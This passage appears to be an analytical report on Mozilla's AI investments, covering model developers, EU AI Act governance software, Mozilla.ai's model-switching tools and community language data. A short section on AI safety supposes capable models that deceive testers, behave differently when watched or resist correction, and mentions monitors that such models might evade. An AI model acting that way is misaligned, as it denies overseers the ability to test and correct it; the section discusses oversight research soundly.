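These tests probably make the models look more alike than they are. When three models score 99.9, the test can't show which is best. OpenAI and Anthropic have also since released stronger models than those in the table. The scores come from different organisations that ran the tests in different ways, and *Endeavor*, Flower Labs' documentation, advises readers to treat the comparison as "indicative".

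Endeavor gives businesses a way to depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic. They can pay Flower to run it, or install it on their own machines and decide when to upgrade. Lane told the Times that Europe should not have to "rent its intelligence indefinitely" from a few American companies.

But Endeavor is not an open model. Flower distributes it privately under licence, and in late 2026 customers still had to request access. Mozilla's investment has therefore helped a company whose best model is less open than the ones it was built from. Flower would also struggle to keep Endeavor competitive if other developers stopped releasing strong models.

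### Adaption

Adaption has raised far more than the other young companies here. Its founders, Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, came from the Canadian AI company Cohere, where Hooker was vice president of research and Roy was director of inference computing, the work of running finished models. Fortune (2026) reported in February that they had raised $50 million in a seed round led by Emergence Capital, with Mozilla Ventures participating.

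Chowdhry (2026), in *Adaption Labs*, gives the company's valuation as $1 billion. At that price, the round's investors together would have bought about 5% of the company, instead of the 20% common at the seed stage. If Mozilla invested $640,000, the upper estimate of the fund's average investment, it would own about 0.06%.

Hooker objects that most models stop learning once their training ends, so users have to compensate by writing careful instructions, or prompts, each time. She considers this a dead end and wants systems that keep learning as people use them, without expensive retraining. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sara Hooker's Adaption Labs raises $50M to build AI that learns continuously* (2026), she said she would measure progress by how far Adaption eliminates the need to adjust prompts, not by benchmark scores.

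Adaption's first products are more conventional than this. Customers can use its data platform to create training examples or adapt existing ones to other languages, then fine-tune a model on the data with AutoScientist, which Adaption introduced in May 2026. Mozilla Ventures' *These Startups Are Building Advanced AI Models Without Data Centers* (2025) links to a later news report that describes AutoScientist as "an automated approach to conventional fine-tuning". AutoScientist could make adaptation quicker and cheaper, but it is still a round of training that ends, much like what Oumi offers, and not yet the continuous learning that Hooker has in mind.

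The available results are limited. Simplify's *Adaption Labs*, a profile on a jobs website, reports that AutoScientist improved performance by 35% in the company's own tests across eight fields, but notes that no independent party has confirmed the figure. According to the same profile, a pilot with AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted 750,000 examples to local needs and saved 56 hours of engineering work, or about seven working days. That saving is useful but modest for a company with this valuation.

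Adaption's data platform supported 242 languages by autumn 2026. This may be its most useful contribution to Mozilla's plan to serve languages that the large companies neglect. If Adaption can make good training data for these languages cheaply, local developers could improve an open-weight model themselves instead of waiting for OpenAI or Anthropic to improve theirs.

But customers may only be exchanging one supplier for another. Simplify reports that Adaption's tool for creating datasets runs only on the company's own servers, with no documented way for customers to host it themselves. Adaption would do more to reduce dependence on closed models if customers could take both the data and the finished model elsewhere.

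### Union.ai and Jozu

Union.ai and Jozu work on less visible parts of the process. Union.ai develops Flyte, a program that coordinates the steps of preparing data, training a model and putting it into use. Mozilla Ventures said it invested in the company partly because a step that works in a demonstration can slow down or fail when thousands of people use the system. Jozu promotes open standards for packaging AI models, so that a team can move a model and the files it needs from one system to another.

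Flyte is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software for many companies. This probably does more to keep Flyte open than Mozilla's small stake could. If someone bought Union.ai and lost interest in open source, other companies could keep developing Flyte.

Founders at Mozilla's Barcelona meeting argued that openness can protect a business from competitors. According to Mozilla's summary, they see "shared infrastructure that people trust" as the strongest advantage. Mozilla cited Flyte and Jozu as examples. Neither company makes the models that run on its software. The software mostly reduces dependence on the large cloud companies' own tools, and businesses could use it just as well with models they keep private.

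### Hugging Face

Hugging Face matters more to open AI than any other company in the portfolio. Transformer Lab's users download models from Hugging Face's website, and Lidin and colleagues published Covenant-72B there. Hugging Face also makes some models, including SmolVLA, but it contributes mainly by helping people find and use models made by others.

Mozilla has not disclosed the size of its stake in Hugging Face, but it must be tiny. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. At that price, $640,000 would buy about 0.014% of it, and even the fund's entire $35 million would buy less than 0.8%.

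Mozilla would therefore have no say if Hugging Face began charging for downloads or sold itself to a large technology company. Developers could move their open-weight models to another site, since many people already have copies, but would lose the convenience of having nearly everything in one place. Mozilla would have more influence as a partner that sends developers and data to Hugging Face than as a shareholder.

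## Companies that test, govern and document AI systems

A bank that wants to use AI has to find out whether it works and, increasingly, prove this to customers and regulators, whether the model came from Hugging Face or OpenAI. Mozilla Ventures has backed at least nine companies that help with this, including Trail, a small company in Munich whose software guides customers through the European Union's new AI law.

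Anna Spitznagel, Sven Hölzel and Nikolaus Pinger founded Trail in 2023. The company raised €1.45 million in July 2024 in a round led by CapitalT that included Mozilla Ventures, according to Tech.eu (2024).

### What AI governance software does

AI governance means the rules and checks that an organisation applies to its own use of AI. Spitznagel said in an interview for Duran's *AI governance rethought* (2025) that many companies still do this work by hand, with unclear requirements, and can see little of what their developers are doing.

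Trail's software starts with a register of every AI system, model, agent and outside supplier a customer uses. It sorts these by legal risk, matches each one to the rules that apply, collects evidence that the customer has followed them, and then drafts the paperwork. Much of the evidence comes from tools developers already use, such as code repositories and shared documents. According to Legaltech Hub, a directory of software for lawyers, Trail's AI agents do some of these jobs but change a customer's connected systems only after a person approves.

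The register may be the most useful part, since a company can't check a tool it doesn't know its staff are using. But the register is only as complete as the information people provide.

### A hiring tool, from entry to finished file

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems. It requires transparency for some others, such as chatbots, and sets no rules for most of the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system.

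Suppose a retailer builds a tool that uses one of OpenAI's models to read job applications and rank the applicants. The personnel department enters the tool in Trail's register, along with its purpose, the data it uses, the person responsible and OpenAI as the supplier.

Trail then suggests a risk class and a legal role. The Act places heavier duties on a "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, than on a "deployer", which only uses one. The retailer is the provider because it built the tool, even though OpenAI made the model. Companies can also become providers without meaning to. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes someone else's AI for a high-risk use, which could include setting up a general chatbot to screen applicants.

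The AI Act's high-risk class excludes systems that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). For the retailer, software that only copies applicants' details into a standard form might qualify for this exception, but a ranking tool almost certainly would not. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision, according to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026). A company that claims the exception must still write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

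Next, Trail turns the legal requirements into tasks for particular people, using a library of more than 500 risks and controls. One risk of a hiring tool is discrimination. The developers might find that it shortlists 30 of 100 men but only 18 of 100 equally qualified women, which is 60% of the men's rate. American regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The AI Act sets no such number, so the retailer has to decide what gap it can justify, though other EU law already forbids it to discriminate.

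Testing for bias against ethnic minorities or disabled people is harder, because privacy law restricts the data needed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, widened the permission to use such data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and the company follows strict safeguards.

The last step is to write the technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV*, the file must cover the tool's purpose, its version and how it works with other software, as well as its development, data, testing, human oversight and monitoring. The retailer has to finish the file before it starts using the tool, and keep it up to date afterwards. Trail can draft much of it from the evidence collected earlier, but someone who knows the tool needs to check the draft, because an automatic summary can contain errors even when it reads well.

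OpenAI's model is closed, so only OpenAI can provide some of the information. The Act requires model makers to pass on certain documentation, but the retailer could check more for itself if it used an open-source model with well-described data.

The provider of a hiring tool normally assesses its own system, signs a declaration that it complies and registers it, without needing an outside inspector's approval. The authorities can ask for the system's documentation later, which makes it important evidence if a rejected applicant complains. Because providers assess themselves, a company could produce tidy documentation for a badly tested tool. Trail makes missing evidence easier to notice, but it can't fix weak testing.

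### Which deadlines apply

The retailer would have needed this file by 2 August 2026 under the original law. The July amendment moved the deadline for hiring tools to 2 December 2027. Other parts of the Act already apply, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

| Applies from | Rule | What it means for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on reading emotions at work | It probably may not score applicants' emotions from video |
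| 2 February 2025, relaxed in July 2026 | AI literacy | The retailer must take steps to help staff understand the tool |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency | If the tool chats with applicants, they must be able to tell it is AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements | Risk management, testing, human oversight and the technical file |

Systems already on the market also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A hiring tool in use before December 2027 is mostly exempt from the high-risk requirements until its provider significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, although software that changes often may not stay exempt for long.

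EU lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament research service's regularly updated *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment delayed the law's excessive demands without fixing them.

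The delay is probably bad for Trail's sales. In May 2025, Spitznagel expected "short implementation deadlines" to create high demand, but customers can now put off much of the work. Tech.eu's *trail* entry, dated November 2026, shows no funding since the 2024 round. Kahn (2026) reported in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’* that Geordie AI, a London company that governs AI agents, raised $30 million in a single round. That is roughly 18 times what Trail raised. Trail may be living on its revenue, but it will struggle to match what Geordie can spend on sales and engineers.

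### What Trail's customers report

Some customers have reasons to buy that don't depend on the AI Act. Unique, a Swiss company that sells AI to banks, used Trail to get certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Unique compared its existing practices with the standard, wrote an AI policy, assessed its risks and exported reports for the auditors. The process took about three months. Unique already held three other certificates, for quality and security, so a company without any would probably need longer.

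Unique says banks often ask about its testing and risk management, and that it can now point to certified processes. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI. It does not show that any particular model gives correct answers or prove compliance with the AI Act.

Trail's savings figures are less convincing. Its home page, *AI Governance made actionable*, advertises 75% less time spent on documentation and 50% lower costs than ordinary audit preparation. Spitznagel told Duran that customers save up to 80% of their compliance time. Trail doesn't explain how it calculated any of these figures. One of the endorsements on the home page comes from Nanabhay, whose fund owns part of the company.

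### Testing agents and protecting data

Galtea tests AI agents before a company lets customers use them. Jorge Palomar and Baybars Kulebi developed the idea as researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, where they saw that developers lacked affordable test data. Galtea raised $3.2 million in March 2026, bringing its total funding to $4.1 million, according to Tech.eu's *Galtea lands $3.2M to cut costly AI testing delays* (2026).

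Its software generates artificial test cases for each customer's agent. According to Mozilla Ventures' *Building the Evaluation Layer for AI Agents*, it checks the quality of the agent's answers, its resistance to attack, and how it copes with realistic users. A bank's test cases might include a confused customer who has lost a card and a fraudster trying to get someone else's balance. The bank can then compare versions of the agent on the same cases.

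Galtea's early customers include the telecoms company Telefónica and the Spanish bank ABANCA. ABANCA's head of AI told IT Brief UK that Galtea had found vulnerabilities "we would likely have missed otherwise" and saved engineers a lot of time. This is better evidence than a general endorsement, because the bank had run its own checks first. But it is one customer's account, and it doesn't include how many vulnerabilities Galtea found or how serious they were. Artificial test cases can also miss unusual things that real customers do.

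HoundDog.ai's scanner reads a program's code without running it and finds places where personal data could leak in readable form, for example into logs, cookies or another company's systems. TeaserClub, an investor database, lists large healthcare and financial companies among HoundDog.ai's users but gives no figures for how many leaks the scanner catches or misses. The scanner protects people's data but leaves the company that holds it in control.

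Lelapa AI, the African language-model company, gives communities more say by treating language data as cultural property and licensing it on terms inspired by Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori people should govern data about themselves. Mozilla says this ensures that the communities benefit from the value they create, but it doesn't report how much money has reached them. Mozilla's annual report names Koodos and Roseman but doesn't describe their products.

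### Whether these tools help OpenAI and Anthropic

The buyers are mostly banks, telecoms companies and other large organisations with a lot to lose from a mistake. Mozilla Ventures (2024) said the customers of Holistic AI, a larger governance company in its portfolio, included Fortune 500 corporations, governments and regulators. Many organisations like these use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, often through a cloud provider.

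Trail's software includes templates for assessing outside AI suppliers, and the company promises to turn governance "from a blocker to the enabler" and get AI projects through development or purchasing faster. If a company's lawyers are holding up a contract with OpenAI, a good risk assessment may persuade them to approve it. Some of Mozilla's investments therefore probably bring customers to the companies it wants to counter.

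Spitznagel, whom Mozilla lists first among its "rebels", wants oversight to help organisations use AI instead of holding them back. There is a good case for this, because employers will use AI to sort applications anyway. A woman whom the retailer's tool would have rejected unfairly is better off if someone tested it, whoever made the model.

Governance can also help small suppliers compete. Founders at Mozilla's Barcelona meeting said that open systems need "boring" features such as audit logs before large organisations will trust them. Unique can use its certificate to answer questions that a bank might not ask a famous supplier. Another Trail customer says on the company's home page that certification won it an important client.

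On balance, these companies do more to advance Mozilla's aim of trustworthy AI than its aim of creating an alternative to the largest firms. Trail could do more for the second aim with information it already collects. A register that lists each system's supplier could show a customer how much of its business would stop if OpenAI raised prices or withdrew a model.

### Two meanings of AI safety

For these companies, safety mostly means that a system obeys the law, works reliably and leaves records an auditor can check. Many AI researchers instead use the word to mean keeping very capable models under human control. They worry about models that could deceive their testers, pursue goals nobody intended or resist correction.

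The two problems need different tests. The retailer can learn a lot by comparing the men and women on its shortlists, because a ranking tool is unlikely to behave differently when someone is checking. Researchers can't assume this about a very capable model. They have to look for signs that it behaves differently when tested, study its internal workings, and design safeguards that would hold even if the model worked against them.

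The AI Act deals with both kinds of safety, but in different places. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes loss of control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, should assess. Even complete documentation for a hiring tool would contain almost nothing about that risk.

None of the nine governance and testing companies appears to work mainly on keeping very capable models under control. Galtea and Fiddler come closest. Galtea's attacks on agents resemble some of the tests that safety researchers run, and Mozilla Ventures describes Fiddler as a monitoring and security platform for businesses that use AI agents. A monitor that stops an agent from sending out customer records would help whether the cause was a bug, a criminal or the model's own aims. But both companies sell protection against ordinary business failures, and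 neither has published results showing that its product would catch a model trying to avoid detection.

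## Mozilla.ai: software for switching between models

Mozilla owns all of Mozilla.ai, which makes software for developers who build with AI, whereas it probably owns only 1% or 2% of a company like Galtea. Mozilla promised Mozilla.ai $30 million in March 2023, almost as much as it set aside for the whole venture fund. In its strategy, Mozilla expected Mozilla.ai to become "a focal point in the open source AI ecosystem" by making open models easier to use, and to look for ways to earn money from this.

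### From research laboratory to business

Mozilla.ai originally planned to work on tools to make generative AI safer and more transparent, and on recommendation systems that don't misinform people, according to *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023). Moez Draief, a former academic at Imperial College and the London School of Economics, ran the company. Its first three directors included Karim Lakhani of Harvard and Navrina Singh of Credo AI.

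Two years later, its main products were all tools for developers and no longer included recommendation systems. John Dickerson, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur AI, took over in March 2025 with instructions to change the company again. He said in SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025) that Mozilla.ai had started as "more of a pure R&D lab" and that he was there to turn it into a business with revenue and outside investors. He planned to hire sales staff and raise a Series A round in early 2026.

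That round does not seem to have happened. *Mozilla.ai*, a profile that the conference organiser AI Engineer last checked in August 2026, mentions only the original $30 million. It describes the company as still "working toward product-market fit", meaning it is looking for a product that enough customers will pay for. Mozilla's latest leadership page lists two directors for the company, Surman and Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian. A lead investor would normally have taken a board seat, so Mozilla.ai probably still depends on Mozilla for money. The original $30 million would pay 30 people $250,000 a year each until about March 2027. Mozilla said in its annual report that it would invest more in the company during 2026, but gave no amount.

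The same leadership page lists a chief of staff and a vice president of engineering but no chief executive. AI Engineer still listed Dickerson in that role in August, and Mozilla does not appear to have announced that he left, so the page may be incomplete.

### Why applications get stuck with one provider

Developers connect an application to a model through an API, a set of rules for sending requests and reading the replies. In *The Control Layer*, published in July 2026, Dickerson describes businesses that use dozens of models, each with its own API, prices, speed and usage limits. Even a business that buys only from OpenAI may run several generations of its models, because developers are reluctant to change an application that works.

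Differences between APIs are probably a smaller obstacle than they used to be. Many providers now accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the developer of a simple application may only have to change the address, key and model name to switch models.

Hosted tools are a bigger obstacle to switching. OpenAI and Anthropic also run code, search the web and process large batches of requests for their customers. Mozilla.ai argues in its launch post *Otari* that a developer who moves to an open-weight model often gets only a basic chat service and has to rebuild the rest. The developer also has to test the application again, and no common interface can remove that work.

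### Moving an application with any-llm

Mozilla.ai's any-llm is a free Python library. A developer writes a request once, and the library translates it for whichever model provider the developer chooses.

Suppose a housing association uses an OpenAI model to sort tenants' repair requests into plumbing, heating, electrical and so on. It wants to move to an open-weight Mistral model on its own computer, using Ollama, a free program for running models locally. The main change looks like this:

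```python
from any_llm import completion

# Before: a closed model on OpenAI's servers
reply = completion(provider="openai", model="gpt-5.4-mini", messages=request)

# After: an open-weight model on the association's own computer
reply = completion(provider="ollama", model="mistral-small3.2", messages=request)
```

Only the provider and the model name change in the code. The association also has to install Ollama, download a model file of about 15 gigabytes and have a computer with enough memory to run it. In return, it stops paying for each request, and its tenants' messages stay on its own machine.

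The new model may behave differently, though. Suppose staff have already sorted 500 old requests by hand, and the OpenAI model matches their sorting on 480 while the Mistral model matches it on 455. If the association gets 200 requests a day, switching to Mistral will raise the number of mistakes from 8 a day to 18. That increase may be acceptable for dripping taps but not for gas leaks, so the association should count mistakes on urgent requests separately.

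It also needs to check that replies still arrive in a format its other software can read, that the local program doesn't cut off long messages, and that tenants who write in other languages get equally good results. Replies could be slow after a storm, when many people write at once. If the results are poor, someone may have to rewrite the instructions, because wording that suits one model can work badly with another.

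In this example, any-llm might save a few hours of programming, but the testing could take days. It does make part of the testing easier, because the association can run the same 500 requests through five models with very little extra code. But any common interface works best for features most providers share, so a developer who relies on something only Claude offers will still be tied to Claude.

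### The other free tools

**any-agent** applies the same idea to agent frameworks, the code that lets a model plan steps and use tools. A developer can run one agent in several frameworks and compare the results. Mozilla.ai now seems to give any-agent less attention, since it is missing from the list of open tools on the company's home page, *We're building a future where AI works for you*.

**any-guardrail** is a library for switching between guardrails, which are filters or small models that check requests and answers for problems such as abuse or attempts to trick the main model. Guardrails report their results in different ways, and the library converts these results to a standard form. Its maintainer explains in *Using Octonous as an AI Safety Engineer* that this limits how much code a developer has to edit when changing guardrails. The developer still has to decide how strict the checks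 should be.

**mcpd** manages connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to reach outside tools and data. Dickerson told SiliconANGLE that developers who pick a server from a public list "have no idea" whether they can trust it, and that Mozilla.ai wanted to recommend good ones. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, created the protocol and released it openly, and Dickerson praised the company for doing so.

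**llamafile** packs a model and the program that runs it into a single file, which works on most computers without installation. Mozilla first released it in 2023, and Mozilla.ai took it over in 2025. Of these tools, it gives people the most independence, because once they have the file, no provider can take it away or raise its price. However, their own computer limits how capable a model they can run.

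### Otari

Otari is a gateway, a program that sits between a business's applications and the models they use. It builds on any-llm and follows an earlier Mozilla.ai product described in *Control LLM Spend and Access with any-llm-gateway*. Businesses can run the open-source version themselves or pay for Otari.ai, which Mozilla.ai hosts.

When an application sends a request, Otari handles it in roughly this order:

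1. It checks the application's virtual key, a replaceable password that keeps the provider's real key hidden.
2. It checks whether the user has any budget left.
3. It chooses a provider according to the business's rules, and can try another if the first one fails.
4. It runs tools such as web search if the model asks for them.
5. It records how much text the model processed and what that cost.

The budget check addresses unexpected costs. Dickerson writes that a feature costing $200 a month in testing can cost $20,000 a month once customers use it, and that most teams find out from the invoice.

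The tools matter more for Mozilla's mission. Otari can give an open-weight model web search and a safe place to run code, provided the model can call tools. This removes one of the main practical reasons for staying with OpenAI or Anthropic.

Some of Otari's basic functions had serious faults until late 2026. Mozilla.ai held an online hackathon, a short programming contest, from 28 October to 11 November. *What Devs Wilding Hackathon taught us about Otari* (Rein, 2026) lists the problems that participants helped fix. When an agent used tools several times within one request, Otari counted only the last step. If an agent took five steps at 4 cents each, Otari would have recorded 4 cents instead of 20, and a user with a $50 limit could have spent $250. A single request could also exceed the limit, and Otari let requests through when a safety check failed to reach a decision.

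Bugs like these are common in young software, and Mozilla.ai deserves credit for publishing them. But cost control is one of the main reasons to buy Otari, so a careful customer would compare its figures with the provider's invoices for a few months.

Privacy depends on who runs the gateway. On its product page, *Own your AI Stack*, Mozilla.ai promises that prompts and responses "never reach Otari servers". This is believable when a business runs its own gateway. It is harder to see how it could hold for every hosted service, because a gateway has to receive a prompt before passing it on. Mozilla.ai writes in *What is an LLM control plane?* that this kind of software sits in the path of "every prompt, completion, and credential". A hospital or bank should probably host Otari itself or get the promise in its contract.

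### Octonous

Mozilla.ai made Octonous for office workers. The user connects applications such as email and document storage and describes a task in ordinary language, and an AI agent carries it out. Octonous closely matches the first commercial product that Dickerson described in 2025, which he said would use open-source parts but would not itself be open source.

The agent has to ask before it "sends, posts, updates, or creates anything", according to *Octonous*, Mozilla.ai's introduction to the product. The user can also edit the content before approving it. If the agent puts the wrong delivery date in an email to a customer, for example, the user can correct it.

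Approval works well when actions are few and easy to check. Someone who has to review 60 small changes a day will probably start approving them without reading them. Users can also schedule tasks to run automatically, but if every change needs approval, a task that starts at 3 a.m. may have to wait until somebody arrives at work.

Mozilla.ai says that Octonous connects directly to applications, without sending data through another company's connection service, and encrypts the stored history. These protections are useful, but the text of a task must still go to whichever model the user picks, so Anthropic's servers will process it if the user picks Claude.

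The company's evidence that Octonous saves time is weak. One example in its *agent showroom* collects records after a technical failure and writes the report, supposedly in 5 to 10 minutes instead of 3 to 4 hours. Mozilla.ai doesn't explain how it measured this. It is also unclear whether the time includes a person checking the report, which could easily take half an hour if the cause of the failure is disputed.

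Octonous faces harder competition than Otari because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sell assistants that work with office applications. Mozilla.ai can offer a choice of models and a nonprofit owner, but its rivals can market their assistants to businesses that already pay for their other software.

### How widely people use the software

Mozilla.ai's home page doesn't name any customers or give figures for downloads or revenue. The company probably had almost no revenue in mid-2025, since it had not yet launched a commercial product and Mozilla didn't list it among its sources of non-search income. It was still looking for product-market fit a year later, so its revenue is unlikely to be anywhere near the $25 million a year that Mozilla wants from at least three of its organisations.

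Otari had 267 stars on GitHub about three months after Mozilla.ai created its repository, according to SourcePulse's *otari by mozilla-ai*. By comparison, Oumi had nearly 9,000, and llamafile has more than 20,000, most of them from before Mozilla.ai took it over.

The hackathon is more encouraging. Of the 252 people who registered, 98 submitted a project, and participants opened 165 issues (bug reports or requests for changes). The winner, Hitakshi Arora, made 26 contributions to Otari and any-llm. Her project creates a team of AI assistants for the messaging service Slack and gives each one its own Otari key, which makes it a realistic test of the product's intended use.

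However, people enter contests for many reasons, and after about two dozen projects got full marks, the judges used contributions to Otari's code to break the tie. Whether participants still use Otari next spring will be more informative than how many took part.

Otari also has two well-established rivals. LiteLLM, from the start-up BerriAI, is an open-source library and gateway that had tens of thousands of GitHub stars by 2025. OpenRouter is a hosted marketplace that raised $40 million that year.

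| | Otari | LiteLLM | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | More than 40 providers | More than 100 providers | Hundreds of models |
| Can customers host it themselves? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it sell access to models? | Yes, through Otari.ai | No, customers bring their own keys | Yes |
| Owner | Mozilla | Venture-backed start-up | Venture-backed start-up |

LiteLLM is the closer rival, since it also offers virtual keys, budgets and automatic fallback to another provider. Mozilla.ai's main technical argument for any-llm is that it uses the providers' own software packages where it can, whereas LiteLLM mostly reimplements their interfaces. That should make any-llm easier to keep up to date, but most developers will care more about whether a library supports the model they want and whether other users have already found the bugs.

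OpenRouter is simpler for someone who wants to try many models with one account and doesn't need to host anything. It can also be one of Otari's suppliers. The runner-up in the hackathon found a mistake in how Otari priced requests made with an OpenRouter key.

Mozilla's ownership may be Otari's best advantage. A large model company could buy either start-up and favour its own models, while Mozilla would have little reason to sell Otari to OpenAI. This matters to a business that plans to route all its AI requests through one program for years. It probably matters less to a developer choosing a library, and many businesses start with whatever their developers already use.

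### Whether a neutral switch helps OpenAI and Anthropic

Mozilla.ai's products also bring business to the companies Mozilla wants to counter. Otari.ai customers can buy access to closed models without opening an account with the provider. A business that had avoided OpenAI for fear of getting stuck may now sign up because leaving looks easy. The housing association could also switch back to OpenAI by changing the same two values.

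Mozilla's best reply is that a company has less power over customers who can easily leave. Suppose a business spends $20,000 a month on OpenAI's models, and a competitor offers one that is just as good. Moving would cost $60,000, of which $20,000 is for changing code and replacing tools and $40,000 is for testing. If the business wants to recover that cost within a year, OpenAI can charge up to $5,000 a month more than its competitor before moving becomes worthwhile:

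$$\text{largest extra charge per month} = \frac{\text{cost of moving}}{\text{months to recover it}}$$

If Otari removes the whole $20,000 for code and tools, the limit falls to about $3,300. OpenAI then has to keep its price closer to its competitor's, so the business benefits even if it never leaves. These figures are invented, but it is probably common for the software to lower the cost of leaving and for testing to make up much of the remaining cost. Galtea could do more to reduce the cost of testing, since its customers can run the same test cases on several models.

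The reply also depends on customers having suitable alternatives. Dickerson argues that many models are now "good enough for so many tasks", which is likely true of sorting repair requests or summarising emails. For the most difficult work, a business may want only the strongest models, and most of those are closed. Otari would then help it bargain with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those companies would still get the money. This would be of some benefit to the customer, but it would achieve much less than building an alternative.

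Mozilla.ai has designed Otari to make leaving closed models fairly easy. Every organisation on Otari.ai automatically gets access to open-weight models that Mozilla.ai provides, with the same budgets and tools. One hackathon participant built Offramp, which examines an application's real requests, shows which could move from expensive closed models to open-weight ones, and writes the Otari rules to move them. Mozilla.ai would strengthen its case by making a similar tool a standard part of Otari.

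The objection is stronger for Octonous. Its built-in models come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *Octonous Open Beta*, and anyone who wants a different model has to supply it. Developers can do that without much trouble, but Mozilla.ai made Octonous for people who are not developers. Most of them will probably use one of the three built-in providers, so each new Octonous user is likely to become another customer of the companies Mozilla wants to counter.

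## Data, research and grants in the public interest

Developers can use Otari to switch among more than 40 providers, but that helps little when every provider's models handle a person's language badly. The public-interest part of Mozilla's strategy is meant to meet such needs. The Mozilla Foundation and projects that began there do most of this work.

Poor language data can lead to serious mistakes. In *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, Pollard (2026) gives the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who says her water has broken. A model with too little data in her language might tell an English-speaking nurse that she has "thrown away water".

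### Common Voice

Common Voice is a public collection of recorded speech that developers use to train and test speech-recognition software. Mozilla started it in 2017.

A volunteer picks a language on the website and reads a short sentence aloud. Other volunteers listen to the clip and vote on whether the speaker read the sentence correctly. Two votes in favour approve a clip, and two against reject it. In a newer version, people answer a question in their own words and other volunteers write down what they said. This works better for languages that people rarely write, and the recorded speech is closer to ordinary conversation.

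The votes catch misread words and bad microphones, but listeners may also reject accents they don't know, which are often the ones the project most needs.

By November 2025, Common Voice had more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). That averages about 100 hours per language, but English alone has thousands of hours, and many other languages must therefore have far less. Mozilla has put the number of contributors at both 750,000 and more than a million. Even with the lower number, the average contributor has given less than two and a half minutes of speech.

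Large AI companies also use the recordings. OpenAI, for example, tested its Whisper speech-recognition model on Common Voice in 2022. It didn't need permission, because Mozilla released the recordings with almost no restrictions.

### Letting communities set the terms

As generative AI spread, some communities that had contributed to Common Voice began to ask who benefited when large companies used open data. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI’s data economy around trust* (2026) reports that some still wanted their data open to everyone, while others wanted payment or more control. Mozilla created the Data Collective to give them a choice.

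An organisation that uploads a dataset to the Collective decides who may use it and for what. It can allow any use, ask for credit, limit the data to research or education, restrict it to certain regions or types of organisation, or charge a fee. In an interview with Cullen (2026), *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, the Collective's founder, EM Lewis-Jong, explains that some owners give a company their data for free in exchange for free use of the resulting model. Others accept commercial use by anyone except a tech giant, according to Axios.

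Mozilla Data Collective grew from about 300 datasets at its launch in November 2025 to more than 600, from over 190 organisations, by May 2026. However, the number of datasets is a poor measure of the amount of data. One dataset on the site consists of 1,990 English sentences in an 86-kilobyte file.

### One dataset, from speaker to buyer

The Institute of African Digital Humanities offers a dataset of short speech clips with matching text in Bamun, a language of western Cameroon also known as Shupamem. A developer could use the dataset to build software that reads Bamun aloud.

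After the speakers made their recordings, the Institute had to get the dataset through the Collective's review. The Collective checks every organisation and dataset. It rejects copyrighted material if the uploader doesn't hold the rights, even if the uploader claims fair use.

Suppose a company runs a telephone health service in Cameroon and wants a Bamun voice for it. The company describes what it needs to the platform's search assistant, finds the dataset and asks for access. If the Institute has chosen to approve each user, the company can't download the dataset until the Institute agrees. If the Institute charges $2,000, the Collective adds a 5% platform fee, so the company pays $2,100 and the Institute receives the full $2,000.

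The Collective pays the Institute, not the speakers, so how much the speakers get depends on their arrangement with the Institute. Lewis-Jong told Cullen that the Collective has rules on how data workers are paid and has turned down business that would break them. Still, communities keep 100% of what they charge, as promised, only if the uploader is the community or shares the money with it. When the Mozilla Data Collective (2026) opened paid datasets on 30 July, the first sellers included the language-data companies Pangeanic and TAUS, as well as Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in poor communities to produce data.

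The Institute would also lose most of its control once the company had the file. At the launch, Lewis-Jong admitted that there was no way yet to enforce custom terms. By September 2026, the Collective had automatic checks on requests, a process for taking datasets down, lawyers in several countries and users who report misuse. Lewis-Jong acknowledged that these don't guarantee "a zero chance of bad actors".

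The terms are hardest to enforce against a company that ignores them, trains a closed model on the data and deletes the file, because outsiders could rarely prove what it had done. So the terms will work best with companies that already want to follow them, perhaps because the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

Uploaders may also find it hard to act together in a dispute with the Collective itself. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) required data providers to take disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions. That fits badly with Lewis-Jong's support for collective bargaining, although the terms date from before the Collective became a British company and may have changed.

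### Who owns the Collective and pays for it

The Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced in May that the Collective had become a separate, "mission-locked" company in the United Kingdom. Under a mission lock, a company's founding documents usually commit it to a social purpose and make that purpose hard to change. Lewis-Jong told SiliconANGLE that nonprofits can struggle to build large systems that last, while start-ups with venture investors face pressure to put growth first.

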